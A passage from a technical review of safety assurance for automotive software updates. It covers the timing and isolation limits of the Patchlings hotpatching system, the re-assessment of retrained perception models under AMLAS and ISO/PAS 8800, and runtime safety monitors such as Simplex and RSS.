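| Increase in firmware size | 8.19 KB (6.45%) | 61.71 KB (6.34%) |
| Time per placeholder if the task has no patch | 2.1 µs | 1.5 µs |
| Time per placeholder, with dispatcher, if the task has patches | 3.9 µs | up to 3.3 µs |
| Pause in flash access during a patch write | 69 µs | 44 µs |
| Pause in flash access during an erase | 5,920 µs | 5,920 µs |

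The dispatcher took about 190 clock cycles on FreeRTOS and up to 260 on Zephyr. Zephyr looks faster only because the processor ran at a higher clock speed.

These times are small for a single call but add up. If a task makes 100 calls to functions with placeholders, the placeholders take 210 µs under FreeRTOS even without a patch, which is 42% of a 500 µs deadline. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could insert placeholders by hand, only in the functions most likely to need repair, but then they have to guess correctly where the faults are.

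The first patch in a task also slows down every other placeholder the task reaches, because all of them now call the dispatcher. On FreeRTOS this adds 1.8 µs each time. With ten placeholders per cycle, the task would need another 18 µs, which is more than the 10 µs buffer in the example. The dispatcher deducts only the patch's own recorded time, so engineers have to assume the slower figure for every placeholder in the original timing analysis and reserve that extra time on top of the buffer.

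The main real-time test used a simulated brake-by-wire system, in which a high-priority brake task had a deadline of 500 µs. Liu and colleagues installed a patch in an unrelated, lower-priority task, and the brake task never missed its deadline. This is good evidence for append-only storage, because even the most urgent task must wait while the ECU writes to flash. The brake task can tolerate a wait of 69 µs if it has that much time to spare, but an erase would last almost twelve times as long as its deadline.

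The test provides little evidence about the timing buffers, because a high-priority task would normally meet its deadline even if a patch made a lower-priority one much slower. A harder test would patch the brake task itself, with a patch that uses nearly all of the buffer, and check the deadlines of all lower-priority tasks.

Liu and colleagues also repaired seven publicly known vulnerabilities, three in FreeRTOS and four in Zephyr. The patches were between 16 and 172 bytes long. They took from 3% to 288% longer to run than the same repairs built directly into the firmware, but the absolute difference was between 3.5 and 6.9 µs in every case. The 288% increase was for a repair that takes only 1.55 µs when built in and 6.01 µs as a hotpatch. Liu and colleagues suspect that this patch uses the processor's cache poorly, but the dispatcher's fixed overhead seems a sufficient explanation, because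 the other patches added about as much time.

The repair with the smallest percentage was in assembly code, which Patchlings supports only experimentally. Liu and colleagues consider assembly patches too likely to hide control and data flows, and leave proper support, with formal verification, to future work. The remaining six repairs are of the kind they propose for ASIL D software.

### Where effects can still escape

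The task mask controls which tasks run a patch, but not which data the patch changes. Liu and colleagues allow patches to modify the program's existing global variables. A patch that runs only in the diagnostic task could therefore write a wrong correction factor into a table that the brake task reads. The brake task would then brake differently even though its instructions had not changed. Memory protection hardware does not prevent this if the two tasks legitimately share the table. Engineers have to trace everything a patch writes, as they would for a conventional change, before they can leave the other tasks out of testing.

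A patched task can also affect another ECU through the messages it sends. It may send different values or send them at a different time, and neither the mask nor the buffer covers the effects on the other ECU. The Jeep failure was of this general kind, since the fault lay in the communication between two computers. In *Safeguarding Over-the-Air-Updates*, Grüttner, Schlender and colleagues propose a contract for each software component, which states what the component needs and what it guarantees in return, such as an answer within a set time. Engineers check the contracts before an update, and monitors check them while the car is in use. These contracts cover timing and resources, so they would not catch a wrong value in a message that arrives on time.

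The timing guarantee depends on correct worst-case execution times, which Liu and colleagues assume developers have determined for every task and patch. If a patch has a recorded time of 7 µs but takes 12 µs, the dispatcher still deducts 7 µs and the processor still idles for 3 µs afterwards, so the task overruns by 5 µs.

Withdrawing a patch is also difficult. A manufacturer can send an empty patch with the same identifier to replace the old one, but this does not restore any variables that the old patch has changed. Liu and colleagues have not settled what should happen if the old patch is running at that moment. Both patches also continue to take up flash space. FCA US could at least return its Jeeps to software that had worked before. An ECU may be left in an untested state after a faulty hotpatch is withdrawn, running the original code with altered data.

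Liu and colleagues describe Patchlings as ready for compliance with ASIL D, but they leave certification to car makers and suppliers because it covers the whole system, from the sensors to the mechanical parts. They did not test Patchlings in a car. More importantly, they measured speed, memory use and deadlines but not validation time, so the argument that Patchlings would shorten months of work is reasonable but untested. The argument is strongest for a small repair that only rejects bad input in one task, and much weaker for a patch that writes shared data, which still needs most of the usual analysis.

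The saving also requires extra work before release. The Patchlings library has about 4,000 lines of C, and every task with a patch depends on its dispatcher. A manufacturer would have to develop and verify this code to the highest ASIL on the ECU. That work makes sense for a platform that will need many repairs over the years, but perhaps not for an ECU that may never need one.

### Other ways to limit a patch

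Earlier hotpatching systems were mostly aimed at medical and industrial devices. *HERA* (Niesler, Surminski and Davi, 2021) uses a debugging unit in some ARM processors. When the processor reaches a chosen instruction, the unit substitutes a jump to the patch, so the firmware needs no placeholders. Switching a patch on takes about 236 nanoseconds, and nothing can interrupt the decisive step. However, the unit can redirect at most six instructions, and the patches are stored in working memory, so they disappear when the device restarts. Niesler and colleagues intended them as a stopgap until the next full update.

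*RapidPatch* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2022) restricts a patch's effects more strictly than Patchlings does. Its patches run in a small virtual machine, a program that executes the patch's instructions one by one and can refuse some of them. A checking tool first classifies a patch as a "filter" patch if it writes no data and calls no functions of the original program. A filter patch can only inspect the input and decide whether the original function should run. The virtual machine blocks it from writing data and limits how many times a loop can repeat. He and colleagues argue that filter patches do not need testing on each type of device. They report that 56% of the vulnerabilities they could patch fall into this group, and that the average delay was less than 8 µs.

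A rule of this kind would close the gap that global variables leave in Patchlings. The bounds check would satisfy it, since it only has to read the wheel number. But a filter can still do harm by rejecting valid input. If a developer typed 2 instead of 3 as the highest valid wheel number, the patch would stop the ECU from updating the fourth wheel's factor, even though the patch itself writes nothing. He and colleagues list such logical errors as an unsolved problem. Skipping the tests of the patched function itself would therefore be unwise for a braking ECU, even if the virtual machine makes some tests of the surrounding software unnecessary.

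*AutoPatch* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2024) generates hotpatches automatically from the official repair, which removes a manual step in which developers can make mistakes. In tests on 62 known vulnerabilities, it fixed more than 90%, with an average delay below 12.7 µs. It excludes repairs that change the program's global state or data structures. *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes repairs that change global variables, and fixed 102 vulnerabilities, each in under 260 clock cycles. Including these repairs means the system can fix more faults, but engineers have more possible effects to examine.

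*Kintsugi* (Mackensen, Niesler and colleagues, 2025) describes a hotpatching system for devices that copy their program into working memory before running it. The system applies a patch when the processor switches between tasks and uses memory protection to stop attackers from tampering with patches. It adds between 0.59 and 3.38 µs. This approach does not suit the many ECUs that run their code directly from flash.

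In *Minimal Binary Patching for Safety-Critical Systems*, Awadhutkar, Tamrawi and Sauceda (2026) keep the patch small by limiting the number of bytes it changes. In a preliminary experiment, recompiling the program after a change to one place in the source code altered thousands of bytes, but they achieved the same repair by changing only a few bytes of the existing program. This preserves nearly all of the machine code that engineers have already tested, and with it much of the old evidence about individual functions. However, the patch's small size does not limit what the changed bytes can do. The limit in the bounds check may occupy a single byte, and a wrong value there would affect every task that calls the function.

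## Re-assure everything, or only what the change affects

When engineers patch a function, they can list the tasks that call it, but they have no similar list of what retraining affects in a pedestrian detector, because the same weights contribute to all its outputs. They can either assess the retrained model from the beginning as a new component or try to work out which parts of the old safety case still hold.

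In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, wrote that current practice would require a full assessment and a new safety case for every retrained model. They reasoned that developers may be unable to predict how even small changes in the training data will affect the model. But they also called it imperative to make the effort more proportionate to the size of the change.

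### A full assessment in six stages

York's method for assessing a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, which run alongside development and each have a template for the matching part of the safety case. A stop-sign detector can illustrate the stages. Hawkins (2025) worked through this example for BSI in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* to explain ISO/PAS 8800, but its steps fit AMLAS closely.

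1. Scoping. The engineers define what the detector does in the car, where the car will drive and which hazards a wrong output could cause.
2. Requirements. They turn the car's safety requirements into measurable ones for the model. Hawkins starts from a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. From this and two other requirements he derives a minimum score of 0.90 on a common measure of detection accuracy, which the model must reach in all the listed kinds of weather and light.
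3. Data. They specify what the images must contain and check that they do. Hawkins's 52,000 or so images came from Germany, so the team had to remove signs that UK roads do not have.
4. Learning. They train candidate models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. Verification. They test the chosen model on images that played no part in its development. In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team assemble these images and add hard cases, such as fog in low light.
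6. Deployment. They check that the component still meets the car's safety requirements when it runs in the car.

A full re-assessment repeats all six stages after every retraining. Scoping may take little time if the detector's job has not changed, so most of the repeated work is likely to be in stages 3 to 5.

The advantage of re-assuring everything is that nobody has to predict what the retraining has changed. Hawkins's team trained many different candidate models and had to test them to find out which met the requirements. The drawback is that cars on the road keep using the old model, including the fault that prompted the retraining, while engineers assess the new one. Developers may also start to save up changes and release them together, which makes each release harder to analyse.

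AMLAS was designed for only some kinds of driving model. Paterson and colleagues focus mainly on conventional networks that developers train on labelled examples before release, not on large language models.

### Keeping part of the safety case

Picardi and colleagues based their alternative, transfer assurance, on transfer learning, in which developers keep many layers of a trained network fixed and retrain the rest. They similarly propose keeping some parts of the safety case and reassessing others.

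The work begins before release, when engineers go through the safety case, look for conditions that would undermine it if they changed, and design monitors for them. For example, the safety case might assume that a car meets a certain kind of object once in ten hours of driving. A monitor can count detections and raise an alert if the rate shifts. A moisture sensor can show when fog has become too thick for a sign detector. If the detector reports a 30 mph sign while GPS places the car on a British motorway, the report is probably false.

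Such monitors don't catch every problem. If a detector starts to miss pedestrians, its detection count may fall, but the count would also fall if fewer people were on the street. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that checking a model's output in operation is often hard because nobody knows the right answer.

When a monitor raises an alert, or a developer wants to improve the model, experts assess the effect on the safety case. They may restrict where the car can drive instead of retraining the model. If they retrain it, they choose a method that keeps as much of the old evidence valid as possible. They then repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS and update the safety case and the monitors. For example, if retraining adds a small set of images of a new kind of object, they would check how the team collected and labelled those images, but might not need to reassess the old data or the fixed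 layers.

This is sound for the old data, since the images and labels have not changed. It is less convincing for the fixed layers. They still compute the same intermediate values for a given image, but the retrained layers can turn those values into a different answer for any image. Engineers therefore cannot use evidence about the fixed layers in place of tests of the final output.

Fixed layers do help if the network has separate output branches, say one for pedestrians and one for traffic signs. If developers retrain only the pedestrian branch, the sign branch gives the same outputs as before and its old test results still apply. This resembles the task mask in Patchlings, which confines a patch to chosen tasks. However, separate branches don't isolate pedestrian detection at night from pedestrian detection by day, because both use the same branch.

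Picardi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no strategy for partly assuring models that developers train in increments, and no guidance on when to collect more data, relabel existing data or restrict the car's use. In 2023, transfer assurance was therefore a plan for a method that still lacked its hardest step.

### Searching for evidence that no longer holds

Automating the search for affected evidence can also reduce the work. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Siemens, describes a prototype that does this for factory vehicles that use a camera for emergency braking. A safety case for one factory may not hold in another with narrower corridors or faster vehicles.

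They tag each piece of evidence and each assumption with terms such as "braking distance", and where possible express it as a formula or a measured value. One of their arguments is that an unnecessary stop is a nuisance and not a danger, because any vehicle behind keeps at least its own maximum braking distance. If the vehicles in a new factory need longer to stop, a query for "braking distance" finds this argument, and the software can calculate whether it still holds.

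If all the evidence is still valid, engineers only update the stored values. If some of it fails, they try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. They have to restructure the argument if it no longer fits the system at all, for example because developers replaced a model that draws boxes around objects with one that labels every pixel.

The method suits changes to a known quantity such as a braking distance. Retraining changes the model itself, so a query for evidence that depends on the detector's outputs would return every test of the detector. The software also misses any connection that nobody has tagged, just as traceability fails when an engineer forgets to record a caller. Cheng and colleagues accept that the argument may have gaps and suggest redoing some tests even when all the evidence appears valid. They consider the method particularly suitable for early prototyping.

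### Recalculating the risk of a crash

In 2017, Salay, Czarnecki and a colleague warned that unstable training makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a template for a safety case that engineers can largely reuse. The structure of its argument depends on the perception task, such as detecting vehicles, and not on which detector performs it. After retraining, engineers measure the detector's error rates again and use a series of formulas to convert them into an upper bound on the risk of a crash.

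In Salay and colleagues' worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. A lidar detector checks for the vehicle in ten frames a second, and tracking software keeps the vehicle's track until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Using physics and simulation, they calculated that a crash becomes unavoidable if the car then goes without braking for about five more frames. A dangerous approach therefore contains at least 14 missed frames, out of 55 at most.

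In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 test frames. Salay and colleagues raised this to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If p is the chance of a miss in one frame and the misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is the sum, for k from 14 to 55, of

C(55, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(55 − k)

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. For p = 6.7% the result is about 1 in 87,000. For crowded scenes they had only 67 test frames, so the allowance for sampling error was much larger. It raised the miss rate from 4.5% to 11.0%, which makes the result about 1 in 485. Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the bound is about 1 in 10,000 per approach.

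Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres, so the bound is one crash per 5,000 km. No manufacturer could release a car on that basis, but the calculation is a demonstration and uses conservative assumptions, such as counting every approach with 14 or more misses as a crash.

The list of hazards, the number of misses that makes an approach dangerous, the frequency of such approaches and the test images all carry over to a retrained detector. Only the miss rates need measuring again, but the calculated risk is very sensitive to them. If retraining raised the miss rate for ordinary scenes from 6.7% to 8%, the same formula would give a risk of about 1 in 12,000 for those scenes, seven times the previous figure. Developers can detect such a change only by running the new detector on all the test images for the hazard.

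The formula may also need to change, because it assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues note that this is wrong for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in frame after frame. Suppose the old detector misses 5% of frames at random. The formula then puts the chance of a dangerous approach at about 1 in 2.6 million. A retrained detector could also miss 5% of frames by always recognising 19 cars out of 20 and never recognising the twentieth. One approach in 20 would be dangerous, although the measured miss rate had not changed. Engineers therefore have to check how the misses cluster after each retraining, as well as how many there are. Salay and colleagues say that a new detector directly affects only the measured bounds, which is true of most of their argument but too optimistic here.

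### Safety cases for end-to-end driving

An end-to-end driving model may have no separate detector output to measure, so its safety case has to rely more on how the whole car drives. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve, describes such a case for Wayve's end-to-end system, AV2.0. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby in which engineers record objections, called defeaters, to their own argument and must either answer each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk.

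Chen and colleagues divide the case into 15 steps, from collecting requirements to maintaining cars on the road. For each step they examine the people, tools, materials, methods and organisation involved, and how the team measures the quality of each. A complete case would have at least 150 parts, and they present a selection of them.

Many of these parts do not depend on the network's weights. For example, the evidence that a test manager is competent consists of a CV and a check of their qualifications and experience. This evidence remains valid after retraining. But counting the parts that remain valid is a poor way to judge how much of the safety case survives, because only a small number of test results support the claim that this particular model drives safely, and retraining puts all of them in doubt. For changes after release, Chen and colleagues list an impact assessment, renewed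 simulation and scenario tests, and an update of the safety case, but they give no rule for how much testing to repeat.

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, also want engineers to start the argument with the first design, revise it as the design develops and keep updating it while the vehicles are in use. They object to the habit of assembling it at the end of development from whatever documents the standards require. Keeping the argument current should make it easier to find the parts that a retraining affects, but engineers still need a technical reason to keep an old test result.

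### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires and how firms use it

ISO/PAS 8800 has 49 binding requirements, according to a Gothenburg master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026). Some of the requirements Hawkins lists help developers prepare for later changes. Developers must plan their datasets so that they can take account of weaknesses observed in deployed systems. They must also tell the engineers responsible for the wider system if the model meets its requirements only in some conditions.

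For cars in use, Clause 14 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) covers collecting field data, evaluating risks found in the field and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument. Subclause 14.8.3 groups retraining with re-validation, re-approval and redeployment, which implies that the old model's approval does not extend to the new one. The life cycle that Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld reproduce from Clause 7 also loops back to earlier steps, so engineers can return to the step that needs work. If the safety argument turns out to be invalid, for example, they re-evaluate the safety requirements. ISO states that the specification covers the principles of established kinds of machine learning and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

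Firms seem to have made little formal use of the specification so far. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 practitioners and researchers, and later six more who judged their proposals. Some had heard of the specification or read it, but the companies largely had no formal process for following it. Eighteen interviews are too few to show what the whole industry does. The specification is voluntary, and companies may hesitate to invest in requirements that ISO is likely to revise. One interviewee, speaking about software releases in general, said that it makes no sense to produce a safety case for each of thousands of updates, and that auditors are usually reasonable about this. Nouri (2025), in *AI-enabled DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving Software*, lists change impact analysis among 11 challenges in releasing such software frequently.

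### Adding night images to a pedestrian detector

An invented example shows which evidence might carry over and which might need to be redone. A car's emergency braking system uses a camera and a learned pedestrian detector, by day and by night. Field reports show that the detector often misses people in dark clothing on unlit roads. The developers collect 20,000 night images, label the pedestrians in them, add them to the old training set and fine-tune all the weights. They do not change the camera, the network's layers or any other software.

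In the table, "recomputed" means engineers repeat an existing measurement or calculation with the new model or data. "Reopened" means they have to decide again whether the argument is sound.

| Safety case item | After the retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards, safety goals and ASIL | Stay | The system does the same job in the same conditions |
| Old training images and their labels | Stay | The files have not changed |
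| Confidence in the training tools | Stays | Same versions, used in the same way |
| Staff qualifications and development process | Stay | They do not depend on the weights |
| Balance of the training data | Recomputed | Night images now make up a larger share |
| Miss and false alarm rates, day and night | Recomputed | Any output may have changed |
| Bound on crash risk | Recomputed | It depends on the miss rates |
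| Execution time | Recomputed | It should be almost the same, and a short test can confirm this |
| Accuracy requirements for night driving | Reopened | The old ones did not prevent the fault |
| Night test images | Reopened | The old ones did not reveal the fault |
| Assumptions about how misses cluster | Reopened | The new model may fail in different patterns |
| Tests of the detector with the tracking and braking software | Reopened | Different errors may make the car brake at different moments |
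| Monitors and their alarm limits | Reopened | Engineers set them for the old model |
| Safety argument and independent review | Reopened | They have to cover the new model |

The new images also need evidence of their own, on how the team collected them and how accurately it marked the pedestrians.

As with the missing bounds check in the braking ECU, the engineers discover that part of the old safety case was wrong. The requirement may have set a single accuracy figure for day and night together, so that good daytime results hid poor ones at night, or the night test images may have come mostly from lit streets. Either way, rerunning the old night tests is not enough, because the faulty model passed them.

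The daytime tests need rerunning even though the developers added no daytime images, because the fine-tuning adjusted weights that the detector also uses by day. For the stop-sign detector, Hawkins lists six conditions, including rain, fog, glare and ambient light. These give 1,728 combinations, although some would never occur on a road. Only 576 of the combinations are dark, but retraining on night images could also affect the results for the other 1,152. Engineers should also compare the scores for each condition separately, because a detector can improve at night and get worse in rain while its overall score stays the same.

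The developers could instead protect the daytime evidence by leaving the old detector as it is and adding a second one that takes over below a certain light level. The car would then behave exactly as before in daylight. The developers would have to show that the switch works reliably at dusk and in tunnels, and the computer would need room for two models.

More of the table would change if the manufacturer had switched the system off on unlit roads because of the weakness and the update switched it back on. The system would then operate in situations that the old safety case excluded, so engineers would have to reopen the hazard analysis and the estimates of how often each situation occurs.

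A partial re-assessment saves work mostly on hazard analysis, old data and records of the development process. The team has to repeat the detector's behavioural tests almost in full, whichever approach it takes. This may not matter much for stored images, since a computer can run them through the new model without anyone relabelling them. Tests with a moving car cost far more, and neither transfer assurance nor tagged evidence justifies skipping them.

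## Limit the learned component from outside

If a car stayed safe whatever its learned component did, engineers would not need to work out what retraining had changed. They could build a fixed part around the component, assure that part thoroughly once, and leave it unchanged when they load new weights. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends such a design, in which learned components are treated as untrusted black boxes and other parts of the system check or guard them at runtime. It argues that trying to make the AI itself trustworthy is intrinsically difficult and usually provides little credible assurance.

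### A simple controller that can take over

The best-known design of this type, Simplex, was first meant to do much the same job as a hotpatch. In the 1990s many factories kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described a way to replace such software while the plant was running, even if the new version contained errors. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on a process used to make semiconductors.

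Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe its three parts:

- The advanced controller performs well but is too complex to verify. It may contain a neural network.
- The baseline controller is simple, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from a certain set of starting states, called the recoverable region.
- The switching logic watches the system and hands control to the baseline controller whenever the system is about to leave that region.

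For example, if a pole balanced on a moving cart leans only slightly, the baseline controller can always bring it upright. If the advanced controller issues a command that would tip the pole too far, the switching logic intervenes while recovery is still possible. The proof covers only the baseline controller and the region, so it holds for any advanced controller. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with such a pole and let audience members put bugs into the running software. They report that these changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

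Simplex also protects timing. The safety software can run at a higher priority than the new software, or the system can count the processor cycles that the new software uses. A new version first runs in the background, where the system monitors its output without using it. The new version takes control once its output has settled, and the system can return to the old version if the switch fails.

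This is the closest counterpart to the limits on a hotpatch. Engineers set a Patchlings timing buffer before writing the patch, and they prove the recoverable region before training the next model. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, 2019) goes further by retraining a neural controller while it is in use. The experiments started with a deliberately under-trained controller that produced unrecoverable actions. In one of them, after retraining during the first 1,000 runs, the system had to switch to the baseline controller only once in the last 1,000. The baseline controller and its proof could stay the same while the weights changed many times.

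### Giving most of the ASIL to the monitor

Part 9 of ISO 26262 lets engineers shift the burden of proof by splitting an ASIL between two elements that both fulfil the same safety requirement. They can split an ASIL D requirement into C and A, B and B, or D and QM, the grade with no ASIL. In the last case, a learned component could be the QM element and a conventional runtime monitor could meet the full ASIL D requirement.

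The two elements must be sufficiently independent, which is a stricter condition than freedom from interference. Engineers also have to show that no single cause, such as a shared sensor, can defeat both. Each element must be able to meet the requirement by itself. For emergency braking, this makes some requirements much easier to split than others:

- **The car must not brake hard for no reason.** A simple monitor can refuse a braking command unless the radar also reports an object ahead.
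- **The car must brake for pedestrians.** The monitor has to notice the pedestrian itself, because it cannot correct a braking command that never comes.

The two requirements also conflict. If the radar misses a pedestrian, the monitor that prevents needless braking will block the braking that the camera correctly requested. The rules for splitting an ASIL cover only malfunctions, so engineers still need evidence under ISO 21448 about the detector's ordinary errors.

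### Driving rules as an envelope

For a car, the limits often take the form of rules about distance and speed. Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems, proposed the best-known set in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It covers gaps in front and to the side, right of way and places with limited visibility. When one car follows another, RSS requires a gap of at least

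v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − v_f² / (2 × B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. In the worst case that RSS assumes, the rear car accelerates at rate a until it reacts and then brakes at its guaranteed minimum rate b, while the front car brakes at its assumed maximum rate B.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. A monitor can calculate this many times a second and brake when the gap becomes too small. None of the terms depends on a network's weights, so engineers don't have to verify the calculation again after retraining.

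However, the check is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. If the road is wet and the rear car can guarantee braking at only 3 m/s², the gap should be about 59 metres, so the monitor needs an estimate of how slippery the road is. The monitor also detects no violation if the perception system reports a 25-metre gap as 35 metres, and it has no gap to check if the perception system misses the car ahead entirely.

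### Freight trains, an electric motor and a second driving stack

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, University of Bremen, 2023) makes one of the strongest arguments for this approach. It argues that today's standards would already allow the certification of freight trains that run with no staff on board and use learned components only for perception. Conventional signalling allocates the route, and conventional software on the train responds to obstacles in fixed ways, such as slowing down. Existing railway standards cover both. Only the obstacle detector has to be judged under newer standards, including ANSI/UL 4600, which covers the safety of autonomous systems.

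The detector has three subsystems, each with two channels. The train treats the track as clear only if all three subsystems agree that it is, and otherwise takes the safe course. Peleska and colleagues calculate that this can keep the hazard rate below 10^-7 per hour, or one hazardous failure in 10 million hours, even if all the sensors are cameras. They limit the result to trains running at up to 120 km/h, because nobody has published reliable failure figures for camera-based detection on faster trains. They consider it infeasible to assure driverless high-speed passenger trains today.

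Their calculation assumes that the three redundant subsystems fail independently. Suppose each subsystem misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion times. But if just 1% of each subsystem's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a kind of obstacle missing from shared training data, all three miss about one obstacle in 100,000. Developers who retrain all three networks on the same new images could therefore weaken the argument even though each network improves.

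The conventional software limits what the detector can influence, but unlike Simplex, the train has nothing else that corrects a missed obstacle. After retraining the detector, engineers can keep the evidence about signalling and braking, but they have to measure the detector's error rate again.

Some learned components in cars are easier to check. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes an electric motor controller in which a neural network replaces a physical position sensor. It was developed at the chip maker Infineon and the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. The network estimates the sine and cosine of the rotor's angle from the motor's currents and voltages. Conventional software does the rest of the control, on a chip that complies with ASIL D. The researchers evaluated the network on a test motor that runs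 at 6,000 revolutions per minute, which is less demanding than a full automotive system.

An engineer could add two simple checks to such a controller. The squares of an angle's sine and cosine must add up to 1. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, the rotor turns 36 degrees per millisecond, so an estimate that jumps 90 degrees in one millisecond must be wrong. Both checks stay valid when the weights change. But a network that was always 20 degrees off would pass both, so Scholz and colleagues are right to insist that every model update trigger a reassessment of the safety assumptions.

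For driving as a whole, NVIDIA's DRIVE AV platform runs a safety-certified perception and planning stack alongside an end-to-end AI stack that uses the company's Alpamayo model. This resembles Simplex, but a perception stack is far more complex than the baseline controller for a pole on a cart. The certified stack's evidence can remain valid after Alpamayo is retrained only if the certified stack's own models stay unchanged and that stack can overrule Alpamayo in time.

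### What the monitor cannot see

A computer can directly measure the physical states of the pole and the motor, but not the state of a street. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the longer work behind Bloomfield and Rushby's position paper, acknowledges that it is hard to build a guard for a self-driving car that can perceive other road users without using machine learning. If the guard uses the main system's perception, it shares that system's errors. If it has its own learned model, engineers have to assure that model too, and show that it does not fail on the same pedestrians as the main system.

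Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. A planner or monitor that relied on those predictions would not have detected a need to brake. A separate monitor that detected any solid object moving towards the lane might have helped, but it would also have reacted to many people who were going to stop at the kerb.

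Uber's engineers had worried about such false alarms, so their software delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real, and by then it was too late. They had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever their own system was driving.

Needless interventions can be dangerous too, for instance if a car brakes hard and another hits it from behind. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), switching to a simpler controller is the most common response when a monitor raises an alarm, but it may not be safe for a car on a motorway. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that verification often yields a recoverable region smaller than the real one, so the baseline controller takes over unnecessarily. Their system tries to extend the proved region at runtime. This reduces needless switching,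 but the region then depends partly on what the advanced controller has done, so engineers have to keep a record of the extensions.

A monitor can limit a learned component without checking every output. In safety-case templates for Britain's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish an environment guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. For a pedestrian detector, the environment guard might restrict the car to daylight, and the health guard might check for a blocked camera. Both can be simple because neither has to find pedestrians, but they would not catch a retrained detector that has started to miss people in clear daylight.

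### Multiplying two rates

Suppose a learned planner makes an unsafe request, one that would cause a crash if the car obeyed it, once in 1,000 hours (10^-3 per hour). The monitor fails to stop one in 10,000 of these requests. The rate of crashes from this source is

10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-7 per hour

This calculation is appealing because testers can observe an event that happens once in 1,000 hours much more easily than one that happens once in 10 million hours. It also seems to separate the planner from the monitor, so engineers would measure the monitor once and would only need to count requests after each retraining.

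If retraining raises the rate of unsafe requests tenfold, to 10^-2 per hour, the crash rate also rises tenfold, to 10^-6 per hour, even though the monitor works as well as before. Unless a monitor is perfect, it lets through at best a fixed share of unsafe requests, so more requests lead to more crashes. The evidence for the monitor therefore remains valid after retraining, but it is not enough to show that the car is safe.

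The monitor's miss rate may also change, because it is an average over different kinds of unsafe request. Suppose the monitor misses one in 100,000 requests to follow a car too closely, but one in 100 requests to turn across the path of a fast motorcycle. If nine in 1,000 unsafe requests involve a motorcycle, the average miss rate is about one in 10,000. After another retraining, there are half as many unsafe requests, but one in ten involves a motorcycle. The average miss rate rises to about one in 1,000, so the monitor misses about five times as many unsafe requests as before.

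| Version | Unsafe requests per hour | Share that the monitor misses | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 10^-3 | 1 in 10,000 | 10^-7 |
| More requests of the same kinds | 10^-2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10^-6 |
| Half as many requests, but more with motorcycles | 5 × 10^-4 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 5 × 10^-7 |

In the last row the planner has become safer by itself, but the car crashes five times as often.

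Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found this effect in a driving simulator. They tested five versions of a neural network driver, taken from successive stages of training, in 2,400 scenarios each. They recorded each drive up to the first crash, then replayed it with the same monitor, which used lidar and ordinary software to trigger emergency braking. In the standard traffic, the monitor prevented 76% of the second version's crashes but only 57% of the fifth's, because the fifth version, a better driver, had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle.

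With twice as many vehicles on the road, the result was worse:

| Version of the driver | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

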